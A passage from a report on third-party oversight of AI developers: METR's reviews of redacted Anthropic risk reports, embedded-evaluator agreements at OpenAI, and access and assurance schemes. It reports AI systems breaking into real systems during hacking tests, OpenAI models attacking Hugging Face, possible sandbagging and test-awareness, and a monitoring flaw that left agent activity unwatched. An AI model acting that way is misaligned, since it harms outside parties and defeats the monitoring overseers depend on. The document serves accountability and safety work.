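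Anthropic also asked METR to judge the scope of the redactions in the public version, the reasons given for them, their balance with the public interest, and whether they mattered to METR's disagreements with the report. METR found the redactions small and justified. It recommended summarizing the redacted evidence on how Opus 4 differed from an earlier model and from Opus 4.1, and Anthropic added some of this to the public report. METR agreed with the report's main conclusion. It relied on redacted information to agree that the conclusion also held for Opus 4.1, and it could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the computing power behind the models.

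A year later, withheld material had the opposite effect. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the internal version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low as of July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. So the passages missing from a redacted report would not necessarily reassure its readers.

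METR saw much more for its next assessment, which examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR could publish that disagreement, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative.

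The terms have changed from one exercise to the next. The table includes METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered four companies.

| Published | What METR saw | What the companies could do to METR's text | What METR told readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Full sabotage report, internal review, test samples, answers to questions | Review it before publication; Anthropic changed nothing | Its opinion of the redactions in Anthropic's own report |
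| May 2026 | Internal models and non-public information from four companies | Redact or anonymise their non-public information, or leave the project silently; they could not veto the report | Only the redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions |
| October 2026 | Internal Risk Report only | Veto or redact any of it; Anthropic redacted nothing | That there were no redactions and no changed conclusions |
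| November 2026 | Private Risk Report and extensive other data | Redact non-public information; Anthropic removed most of the best evidence | Which important evidence it could and could not discuss |

The October 2026 terms formally gave Anthropic the most power, but Anthropic removed nothing. In November, after METR had seen more, Anthropic removed a great deal. A reader therefore needs to know both the terms and how the company used them.

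### How to decide what to share

A developer can start by listing the information that bears on the claim under test, noting for each item who needs it to make a decision and what harm a leak could do. A buyer needs to know how often a chatbot refuses dangerous requests, and publishing the figure does little harm. The exact threshold at which a filter blocks a message helps a reviewer judge the filter, but it would also help an attacker, so only the reviewer should get it. Transcripts that contain workable advice about a pathogen should go to a government institute that can store them safely.

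The next step is to choose how much to disclose. Charnock and colleagues divide disclosure into minimal, substantial and comprehensive levels. The first section's table lists what each level contains, and this section's table shows what each level is useful for.

| Kind of information | Minimal | Substantial | Comprehensive | What could leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Gives a rough idea of what the model may know | Helps testers aim at likely abilities | Lets them search the data | Methods of selecting data |
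| Deployment | Helps tell a missing ability from a rule in the system prompt | Shows which tools and settings the product uses | Lets testers check whether outside documents could mislead an agent | Design of the agent software |
| Internal tests | Shows whether outside results conflict with the developer's | Helps readers judge how reliable the results are | Exposes mistakes in the tests | Hazardous details in transcripts |
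| Safeguards | Shows which ones exist | Reveals gaps in what they cover | Lets testers attack the filters separately | Ways to get past the filters |

As a rough guide, Charnock and colleagues suggest the minimal level for a minor update or a low-risk model, and the substantial level for a significant jump in capabilities. They reserve the comprehensive level for cases such as a step change in capabilities or a release that depends on the results. They pair each level with a depth of access to the model, but a sponsor can choose a different level for each row. For example, a reviewer who wants to find out whether a company would notice its model misbehaving needs comprehensive information about safeguards but very little about training data.

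Next, have the reviewer check some of the statements. Suppose a confidential report contains N statements that someone could check, k of them are wrong, and the reviewer picks m at random. The chance of missing every error is

P(miss) = C(N − k, m) / C(N, m)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 200 statements and 10 errors, a reviewer who checks 20 has a 34 percent chance of finding none of the errors. Checking 51 brings that down to 5 percent. But if only one statement is wrong, checking 51 finds it only about a quarter of the time. Random checks are good at exposing a careless report and poor at exposing a single false statement on which everything depends. The reviewer should therefore check all the statements that could change the conclusion, and sample the rest.

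How a reviewer can check a developer's statement depends on what it claims. To check a test score, the reviewer can rerun the test on the same version of the model with the same settings. To check a claim that the developer filtered something out of the training data, the reviewer can search the data for it. Checking a claim about how the developer trained the model may require reading training records and questioning an employee who hasn't seen the official answer.

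Finally, publish a statement of what the public can't see. This one is invented:

> The reviewer read our full report and reran 12 of its 40 tests. We removed five passages from the public version: three about training methods, for commercial reasons, and two about weaknesses in our filters, for security. The reviewer disagrees with one of the commercial removals. Its conclusion about monitoring depends partly on the passages about filters. We will reconsider the commercial removals in two years.

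This gives away no secrets, but readers learn which conclusion they have to take on trust.

### Honest documents can still be wrong

The obvious weakness of confidential documents is that the developer writes them and can make honest mistakes. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems during hacking tests, after searching about 141,000 transcripts for such cases. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, it found a fourth incident in a set that the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later search of about 481 million transcripts, which found no other case as serious.

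METR's request for the transcripts thus exposed a gap before METR had published anything about them, which is a good reason to ask for the underlying records as well as the summary. Nobody can read 481 million transcripts, so Anthropic used an automated scan to pick out 9.2 million and had Claude review those. A reviewer who wants to rely on the result should therefore test the search too, for example by planting known incidents and counting how many it finds.

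### Too much can count as secret

A developer can also call something secret because it is embarrassing. METR's first review is a reason not to assume this, since METR saw everything Anthropic had removed from its own report and thought the removals reasonable. The redactions of November 2026 are harder to judge. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. When the subject is how fast AI is accelerating research, almost any informative detail might fit that description. Some people who worry about a race between companies would welcome withholding such information, but doing so also helps Anthropic commercially.

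It helps to ask for a reason for each redaction and to let the reviewer say publicly which ones it disagrees with. METR did some of this with its table of missing evidence, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

Expiry dates would help with commercial secrets. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given performance every eight months. At that rate, developers would need only an eighth as much after two years, and a training method that was valuable at the start would often be out of date. Instructions for growing a pathogen don't age in the same way and should stay secret.

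### The public has to trust the reviewer

METR has been unusually open about how its need for good relationships with companies affects its work. In its Frontier Risk Report, it wrote that this need had affected which redactions it contested. METR stood by its conclusions, but it sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that weren't particularly relevant to its assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

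Readers can look for signs of independence. METR has repeatedly published findings that Anthropic can't have welcomed, including its doubts about the early warning threshold. METR (2026) released its reviews of both the February and the March version of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, with an appendix on the differences. METR (2026) did the same for a later review of Anthropic's report on automated research. Readers can compare the two versions and see whether METR's criticism became milder.

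A second reviewer with separate funding would be a stronger check, and would cost about $29,000 for a month's work at the rates above. The AI Office could also examine the documents, even if the developer didn't want to share them. But it would have to protect the trade secrets in them, so the public would still have to rely on the Office's reading.

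## Set terms for evaluators who work inside the company

A reviewer of confidential documents depends on what the developer has written down, but an embedded evaluator can also look for undocumented problems by trying out models during training, searching monitoring records and asking staff what worries them. How much of this the evaluator may do, and how much the public will learn from it, depends on the contract.

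### Why evaluators asked to come inside

Until recently, outside testers often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because some of the worst risks arise while the company is using a model internally. For example, a model could run unsupervised copies of itself or tamper with the training of its successor. Many risks also depend as much on the company as on the model, including whether monitors cover every place where the company runs its models and how staff respond to alarms. Testing is also harder when models recognise that they are being tested, but an evaluator inside the company can partly get round this by reading records of what a model did during real work.

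Apollo's main example is an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's AI systems. The behaviour arose long before a final version existed, so Apollo concluded that testing the final version could not have caught it.

Apollo Research accepts that developers know far more about their own training runs than outsiders could learn. But understanding how *scheming* (a model secretly working against its makers' intentions) emerges probably also takes other skills. Apollo argues that a specialist group can build those skills and use them at several developers, which works only if outside reviews become normal.

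Apollo wants to do this work itself, so it has an interest in the argument. But its point about companies is hard to dispute.

### From an attack to a promise

In August 2026, staff from METR and Redwood Research spent six days on OpenAI's premises investigating the Hugging Face attack. Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI safety researcher, was METR's technical contact. Korbak, Wang and Balesni later wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the investigation was unprecedented and that OpenAI was still developing its internal policies during it. They counted it among their proudest achievements at the company.

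Six days is reasonable for a narrow question about a known event, but far too short to search for problems that nobody has noticed. Writing the rules before an emergency also makes sense, because otherwise the company's staff have to guess what they may share with the evaluators.

News of the attack alarmed the AI field, and Anthropic promised to bring in outside evaluators. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", NPR reported. Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also called for embedded evaluators.

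Six days after Altman's promise, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on what such promises should mean. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell, and staff of METR and Transluce, who all signed in a personal capacity. That month, AI companies signed a vaguer accord with the White House, which Anthropic describes as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators.

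### Five agreements

Anthropic was the first to act, announcing on 15 October that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees received company equipment and workspace. A Japanese newspaper report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, adds that they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team.

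On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four partners: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internals of models. The table compares the five arrangements. Reinforcement learning is training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results.

| Evaluator and host | Main question | What the evaluator may see | Who gets the results |
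|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | How risky are Anthropic's models and practices? | Nearly what Anthropic's own risk team can see | The public, after redaction |
| METR at OpenAI | What misbehaviour occurred in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and what did its tests and monitors miss? | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | The public, after redaction |
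| Apollo at OpenAI | Could models secretly work against OpenAI, and would its safeguards detect it? | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring records; some researchers | The public, in two reports, after redaction |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well do OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating? | A handful of models with raw chain of thought; selected tests; many transcripts; safety documents | The public, for released models only; a board committee gets the full report |
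| Goodfire at OpenAI | What do a model's internals show about problems in training? | Model internals | Mainly OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire will also publish some findings |

### Scope

Letting evaluators look anywhere allows them to follow up surprises, whereas a fixed scope limits them to the questions the company agreed to. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's rule that assessors get access "based on what each evaluation needs". This limits leaks and works well for a narrow question, but it works badly for an open-ended search because nobody knows in advance which records will matter.

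METR's terms at OpenAI are a sensible compromise. OpenAI picked the training run, but within the agreed limits METR sets its own priorities and designs its own searches and experiments. Finding no problems in that run would still be little evidence about OpenAI's other runs. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to a second METR assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring.

Apollo's agreement shows how much can depend on a vague word. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six people would work inside OpenAI for four months. They were to assess four claims:

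- Training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' controls.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

For the first stage, OpenAI promised "selected" models and checkpoints and "relevant" training data. Less than three weeks later, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope as "one part of one model's training". Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, reports that OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". Chen was also disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence the decision while talks continued.

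"Selected" could mean one training run or twenty, so each side may believe it is keeping to the agreement. But if Meinke is right about the scope, Apollo can't assess all four claims. The third, for example, concerns internal use, which Apollo can't assess from one part of a training run. Nightingale, a nonprofit AI safety group, also concluded that the access was insufficient for the claims Apollo was supposed to assess.

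The company and the evaluator could avoid this kind of dispute by attaching a list to their contract. The list would pair each model, training run and period of internal use with the claim it is meant to test. If the company later removes an item, the evaluator should be free to drop the matching claim and say why.

### Premises, devices and staff

OpenAI will provide Transluce with on-site devices, computing infrastructure and temporary workspace. This keeps confidential information on OpenAI's systems, but a company that owns the devices may be able to see what the evaluators search for and write. The contract should specify who may read the devices' activity logs and bar the teams under assessment from reading them. It should also specify which notes the evaluators may keep, since they may need to defend their findings a year later.

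Transluce reports that OpenAI must approve each embedded staff member beforehand, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Any company would want such checks for people who will see unreleased models. But a company could also use them to reject a well-qualified critic and call this a security decision. One remedy is to limit the grounds for rejection in writing and let the evaluator publish how many people the company turned down.

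OpenAI's protocols also cover conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods, which are generally waits before someone can take certain jobs. A long wait has the same drawback as a non-compete clause.

### Payment and independence

Transluce and its staff accept no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, although OpenAI covers computing costs. Evaluators who refuse payment need other funding. Apollo's team, six people for four months, is the same size as the one in the worked budget, where the evaluators alone cost $700,000.

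Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Equity and financial dependence are easy to check, but operational independence is harder to achieve while the company controls their access.

The Forum's signatories would allow a company to pay its evaluators, as long as the payment does not depend on what they find. They also ask that companies not own or govern their evaluators, or do other significant business with them. A consulting firm such as Accenture, which Anthropic has also engaged as an evaluator, should therefore disclose what else it sells to the developer or buys from it.

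The signatories also want evaluators protected from retaliation, so that those who publish unfavourable findings need not fear a lawsuit or the loss of their funding. A promise of continued funding after an unfavourable report is most valuable if it comes from someone other than the company.

Goodfire's role is closer to a contractor's. OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's work and will use it to make models safer. Mowshowitz also thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He mentions a report in *The Information* that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. Such work may well improve safety, but the public shouldn't count it as an independent check on OpenAI.

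### Talking to employees

Staff can tell an evaluator which monitors they don't trust or which tests the company quietly abandoned. Sydney Von Arx, who founded Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots". Von Arx said that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack.

Apollo's evaluators can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more people. The Forum's signatories want candid one-on-one conversations with relevant staff.

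Apollo also can't publish information based on these conversations unless it can establish the finding independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. Suppose an employee mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week (an invented case). Apollo has three options:

1. Find the gap in the monitoring records and publish it as its own finding.
2. Ask OpenAI for an attestation, and publish the fact with that support.
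3. If OpenAI declines, say so and explain how this limits Apollo's conclusions.

The rule keeps rumours and misunderstandings out of the report, and the third option stops OpenAI from hiding its refusal. But asking for an attestation reveals that somebody has talked. If only five approved employees know about the monitor, the company can easily guess who it was. Evaluators can reduce this risk by looking for records first and asking for attestations on several subjects at once.

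### The dismissed researchers

The danger to employees became a public issue in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. The accusations included sharing confidential information with METR.

A company can have good reason to dismiss someone for sharing confidential information with an outsider, even if the recipient has signed a non-disclosure agreement. The agreement may cover only certain subjects, and a company that can't control which secrets are shared will be reluctant to invite evaluators in again.

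The three researchers deny that they went beyond their jobs. In a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, they wrote that Korbak had made every effort to follow OpenAI's policies on the Hugging Face investigation as they stood at the time. Balesni had been working with people outside OpenAI on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning readable. According to the letter, Balesni coordinated this work with board members and senior executives and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

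The letter also addresses matters unrelated to METR. Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting, and had asked for the access to be removed when it was no longer needed. Wang accidentally opened a sensitive message and reported it to the executive within minutes. All three deny leaking information about new model designs to *The Information*.

Their account is detailed, but it comes from one side of an employment dispute. Whoever is right, other employees now have reason to be careful about what they tell evaluators. Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors much less access. OpenAI signed new agreements with METR and others in November, but Korbak criticised their limits. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece by people who help AI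 whistleblowers, argued that the dismissals showed the risks of leaving companies to oversee themselves.

The three asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. An embedding contract is a good place to list the subjects that staff may discuss with evaluators, rule out punishment for discussing them, and name someone who will answer questions about unclear cases within a day. The Forum's conditions protect evaluators from retaliation, but employees need the same protection to speak candidly.

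### Redaction and publication

The newer agreements are better than METR's June terms for GPT-5.6 Sol, which required OpenAI's approval of the whole account. Transluce has editorial control of its report, and Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that METR can publish its conclusions and that Anthropic cannot veto them.

A company that can't veto an evaluator's report can still remove much of its content. The Forum's signatories would allow redactions only for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security and public safety. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property "and other non-public information", and Anthropic had a similar right over METR's November assessment. Nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public, so the OpenAI and Anthropic terms cover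 almost all the evidence that makes embedding worthwhile.

Anthropic used its right to redact and removed most of the best evidence. METR reports that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure about it. This makes the redactions a greater loss, because another expert might have read the same evidence differently.

Apollo's terms are narrower in one useful way, since OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence but can't ask for removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. Apollo calls such rights "meta-transparency".

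OpenAI will give Transluce at least one model that the company uses only internally, but Transluce agreed not to publish any results about such models, a restriction that goes beyond redaction. Internal use was one of the main reasons for embedding evaluators. The Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, will get the complete report. OpenAI might then fix any problems Transluce finds, but the public will not know whether there were any.

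A better clause might read like this (the wording is invented):

> The company may ask us to remove trade secrets, customers' data, personal data, and details that would help an attacker. It must ask within 15 working days and give a reason for each removal. It may not ask us to change a conclusion. We may publish the number of removals, the reasons for them, and which conclusions depend on removed evidence. We may publish results about an internal model once the company releases it, or after one year.

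The last sentence still lets the company hide a problem for up to a year. An evaluator who finds an immediate danger needs a faster way to warn someone who can act, such as the board or a government agency.

### Disputes

Transluce takes disagreements about access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI first. It can then go to OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee, or raise concerns directly with the committee if necessary. This is close to the prompt and unfiltered communication with the board that the Forum's signatories ask for.

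But every step leads to someone at OpenAI or its parent foundation, so the most effective thing an evaluator can do is publish the disagreement. Transluce has promised to publish a list of refused requests, but only in its report, which has not yet appeared. Meinke's public complaint put pressure on OpenAI much sooner, though Chen's reaction suggests that it also strained the relationship.

Short projects need deadlines for resolving disputes. A two-week wait for an answer would take up a third of Transluce's pilot. The contract could give the company three working days to answer a request for access, and extend the assessment by the length of any further delay.

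### Is this employee-level access?

Employees' access varies, and a salesperson at an AI company may see less of a model's training than Apollo will. The Forum's signatories therefore compare evaluators with senior employees who carry out similar risk assessments. Evaluators should have access to the same systems, data, tools and physical spaces as those employees, with exceptions to protect customers and other third parties.

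As written, Anthropic's agreement with METR comes close to this standard, but OpenAI's agreements do not. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that, before the dispute over scope, Apollo had said the terms fell below its standard for a credible embedded evaluation. After the November announcement, Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

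OpenAI told NPR that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time and share what it learns. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they matter most for the safety claims being tested. OpenAI and Transluce plan a more complete assessment with broader and deeper access in early 2027, after their pilot.

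A gradual start is reasonable, since both sides have to learn how to protect secrets without obstructing the work. The argument about missing standards is weaker, because by November the Forum had published its five conditions and AEF-1, and OpenAI could have adopted them or explained which parts it rejected. A lack of standards also doesn't explain why Altman promised employee-like access two months earlier.

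Many of the critics have interests of their own. Several signatories of the Forum's letter run or work for organisations that would benefit from more access, and Korbak had just lost a job at OpenAI. But Transluce's description of its own terms is enough to show that OpenAI has not yet kept the promise. Mowshowitz is fair in welcoming the pilots as valuable work that nobody forced OpenAI to allow, while making clear that they don't meet Altman's commitment.

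Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as deeper access. Embedded work is hard for others to repeat because they don't have the same access, so companies have good reason to invite several organisations and let them publish their disagreements, as the Forum's signatories recommend. The signatories also want embedding to add to public transparency and access for other researchers, without replacing either.

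### Checklist for a published assessment

Transluce will use AEF-1, the Forum's standard, to document the conditions of its pilot. The Forum lists METR's Frontier Risk Report as an early example of the standard's adoption. The checklist below builds on the standard and the Forum's letter. If a published assessment leaves questions 3 to 6 unanswered, its reassuring conclusions deserve about as much caution as the company's own.

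1. **Who paid, and what other business do the two organisations have?** Look for investments, consulting work and takeover talks as well as fees. Free computing is normal, but the evaluator should disclose it.
2. **Who chose the people and the question?** If the company could reject evaluators, find out on what grounds. Check whether the evaluators could change direction when they found something unexpected.
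3. **What exactly did they examine, and for how long?** Look for the names of models and training runs, the dates, and the number of working days. Compare these with the conclusion. One training run can't support a claim about a whole company.
4. **What did they request and not get?** A list of refusals is a good sign, because it means that the evaluator was free to publish one. Ask whether the missing material could have changed the result.
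5. **Could they speak to staff in private?** Find out who chose the employees and whether a manager had to be present. Also check whether the company had promised not to punish staff for talking.
6. **What did the company remove?** Look for the reasons and for a statement of which conclusions depend on the missing evidence. Check both the company's powers and how it used them.
7. **Which facts rest on the company's word?** The evaluator should mark every attestation and separate it from what it verified. If the company declined to attest to something, the report should mention that too.
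8. **Who has the full version?** A board committee can order changes, but it may not want to publish bad news. Check whether a regulator or a second evaluator has also read it.
9. **Who disagrees?** Look for differences between evaluators, and between them and the company's own staff. If everyone agrees, check whether they all worked from the same evidence.
10. **Does the result still apply?** Note the date on which the evaluators last had access. If the company has since changed its models or monitoring, find out whether anyone has checked again.

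## Choose the combination of access and documents

Very few tests need every kind of access and every document covered so far. A sponsor can choose the right combination by starting from the claim in dispute.

1. **Write down the safety claim.** OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) distinguishes three common kinds: claims about what a model can do, about how well its safeguards hold, and about how two models compare. To find the limit of a model's abilities, testers need the best tools and software that a capable user would have. To compare two models, they need the same tasks, scoring and budget for both. OpenAI leaves open how outsiders should test for misalignment.

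2. **Ask what evidence would show it false.** If no result could count against the claim, rewrite it. Also ask what could make the result misleading. For example, Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would underperform on purpose if high scores might lead OpenAI to block its release or remove some of its knowledge. The model still answered correctly. But in 52 percent of samples its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none in the control condition, so its good behaviour is weaker evidence than it looks.

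3. **Find the least access that would yield that evidence.** If two kinds of access would both work, the risk ratings from RUSI (2026) can help identify the safer one. Sometimes the tester doesn't need the model at all. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, describe a flaw that METR found in Anthropic's monitoring. Changing a single software setting made the system misclassify the activity of internal AI agents, which then had a much lower chance of being monitored. No amount of access to the weights would have revealed this.

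4. **Add the documents needed to interpret it.** These include the version, settings and safeguards that a good model card gives. If scores were still rising at the highest token budget, as they were in AISI's simulated network attacks, readers need to know that the result is a lower bound.

The third and fourth steps also determine which facts the testers should establish themselves. The LessWrong post *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* distinguishes producing facts from analysing the evidence a company reports, and predicts that outsiders will need to produce only a small share of the facts. That seems right for most tests, as long as outsiders produce the facts that could overturn the conclusion.

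### Access levels and the EU code

A sponsor can use a published scheme instead of negotiating every item separately. Charnock and colleagues combine model access, information and time into three levels, each of which includes everything in the one before. They match each level to one of the standards that the EU code allows for "appropriate" access.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Standard in the code |
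|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with checkpoints, raw chain of thought, a reduced-safeguard model and filters that testers can switch off | Mostly minimal, but more about safeguards | At least 20 business days | Best practice |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning, token probabilities, sampling controls, the filters' responses | Tool configurations, settings, detailed test methods | At least 20 business days | State of the art |
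| AL3 | Activations, gradients, fine-tuning towards any objective, the filters themselves | Breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports, filter thresholds | More than 20 business days | More innovative |

In the code, "best practice" means the methods that developers generally accept as best for assessing and reducing systemic risk. The "state of the art" is the forefront of research, governance and technology, and "more innovative" methods go beyond it. The code doesn't match kinds of access to these standards. Charnock and colleagues inferred the matches from the code's other provisions and from what companies had already done, and they warn that meeting the "best practice" or "state of the art" standard may not be enough to comply.

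Their description of AL1 testers as having too little time to design new tests conflicts with their table of requirements, which gives those testers at least 20 business days. If the table is right, all the pre-release tests listed in the section on costs fell short of AL1, the lowest level.

Charnock and colleagues think companies could offer AL2 today. Developers have already provided fine-tuning, token probabilities and some sampling controls, and OpenAI and Anthropic have given government institutes details of their filters. Developers provided these at different times and for different models, so it is still unclear how well they would all work together in one test.

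### Assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues, led by AVERI, propose AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident an auditor can be in conclusions about a company. The cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Length | What auditors get | What they could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access with chain of thought and logits; some documents and interviews | Abilities that take skill to bring out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
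| AAL-2, moderate | Months or longer | Grey-box access; decision and incident records; staff from several departments | Problems in areas they didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; authority to examine any system or decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, surprise inspections | Completely new ways to evade checks | Several million dollars a year |

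Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, but thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 if serious investment began soon.

The two scales measure different things. Testers could have AL3 access to one model and still learn little about a company that runs five others internally. Levels with the same number aren't equivalent either, since AAL-1 includes logits, which Charnock and colleagues count as grey-box access. A sponsor can use the access levels to draft a request and the assurance levels to decide how strongly to word the conclusion. A published report should name the scale it uses and list the access testers had, because "level 1" alone is ambiguous.

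### The parity rule

Apollo Research and AVERI propose a simpler rule in Apollo's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026). Outside testers should get access equivalent to what the company's own testers relied on, unless the company can show that the outside testers don't need it or that an alternative would work as well. The company therefore has to justify a refusal, and the standard rises automatically as its own testing methods improve. In their paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues would extend equivalent access to staff, systems and documents. They add that a company should refuse a further request only for a specific reason, which it should share with the evaluator.

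The parity rule gives outsiders little access if the company barely tested the model itself. Apollo and AVERI therefore also want a minimum level of access that includes the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, activations and models with reduced safeguards. The EU code also helps, because it requires companies to give in-house testers adequate access, including activations, gradients and logits where appropriate. Under the parity rule, a company that follows the code would have to give outsiders the same access.

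Parity with a company's own testers can also give outside testers too little access. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of AI companies, says the purposes of outside assessment include confirming a company's claims, adding independent methods and supplementing the company's expertise. Parity is usually enough to confirm a claim, but specialists with skills the company lacks may need access that its own testers have never requested.

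These schemes are not independent. Stephen Casper co-wrote both papers with numbered levels, and people from Apollo contributed to AVERI's. Their agreement that testers need more access is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if separate groups had written them.

### When deeper access pays

Let p be the chance that a model has a serious hidden fault, and L the loss avoided by finding it. Let d₁ be the chance of finding the fault without deeper access, and d₂ the chance with it. The expected loss from a missed fault is p(1 − d₁)L in the first case and p(1 − d₂)L in the second. Deeper access is worth the difference, so it pays if

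p × (d₂ − d₁) × L > C + R

where C is its extra cost and R the expected loss from leaks.

Suppose p is 2 percent, d₁ is 40 percent, d₂ is 70 percent and L is $200 million. The benefit is 0.02 × 0.30 × $200 million, or $1.2 million. If deeper access costs an extra $0.8 million and adds $0.3 million of leak risk, it comes out $100,000 ahead. All these figures are assumptions, and modest changes reverse the answer:

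| Change to the example | Benefit | Cost plus leak risk | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.2 million | $1.1 million | Yes |
| d₂ is 55 percent, which halves the gain in detection | $0.6 million | $1.1 million | No |
| p is 5 percent | $3.0 million | $1.1 million | Yes |
| L includes only the developer's own loss of $50 million | $0.3 million | $1.1 million | No |
| Testers get the four months of full access budgeted earlier, at $1.5 million more than a black-box test, with no further gain in detection | $1.2 million | $1.8 million | No |

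The gain in detection is especially hard to estimate. In the experiments with planted faults, deeper access sometimes helped a lot and sometimes made auditors worse. To reliably tell a detection rate of 40 percent from one of 70 percent, a sponsor would need about 42 audits with each kind of access, which is feasible for AI auditors but not for teams of people. It is more practical to calculate the gain at which the answer changes (27.5 percentage points in the original example) and judge whether these particular testers are likely to achieve it.

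L has to include harm to outsiders. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research", but Hugging Face also had to deal with the break-in and had no say in how OpenAI contained its models. If outsiders would bear $150 million of the $200 million loss, a developer that counts only its own $50 million will reject access that is worth paying for overall. Governments therefore have a good reason to require some tests or help fund them. R has to include harm to outsiders too, since a stolen model could be used against them.

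The formula leaves out false alarms. Suppose deeper access makes a false alarm 5 percentage points more likely, and each one delays a release by two weeks at $1 million a day. That adds 0.98 × 0.05 × $14 million, or about $690,000, to the cost, enough to reverse the original answer. The formula also leaves out some benefits, such as the extra care a developer may take if it expects an inspection.

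### A small firm's hiring tool

Suppose a firm with 30 employees sells software that uses a rented language model to pick job applicants for interview. The firm claims that the software treats equally qualified men and women alike. If the software rejected the same CV more often with a woman's name on it than with a man's, that would be evidence against the claim.

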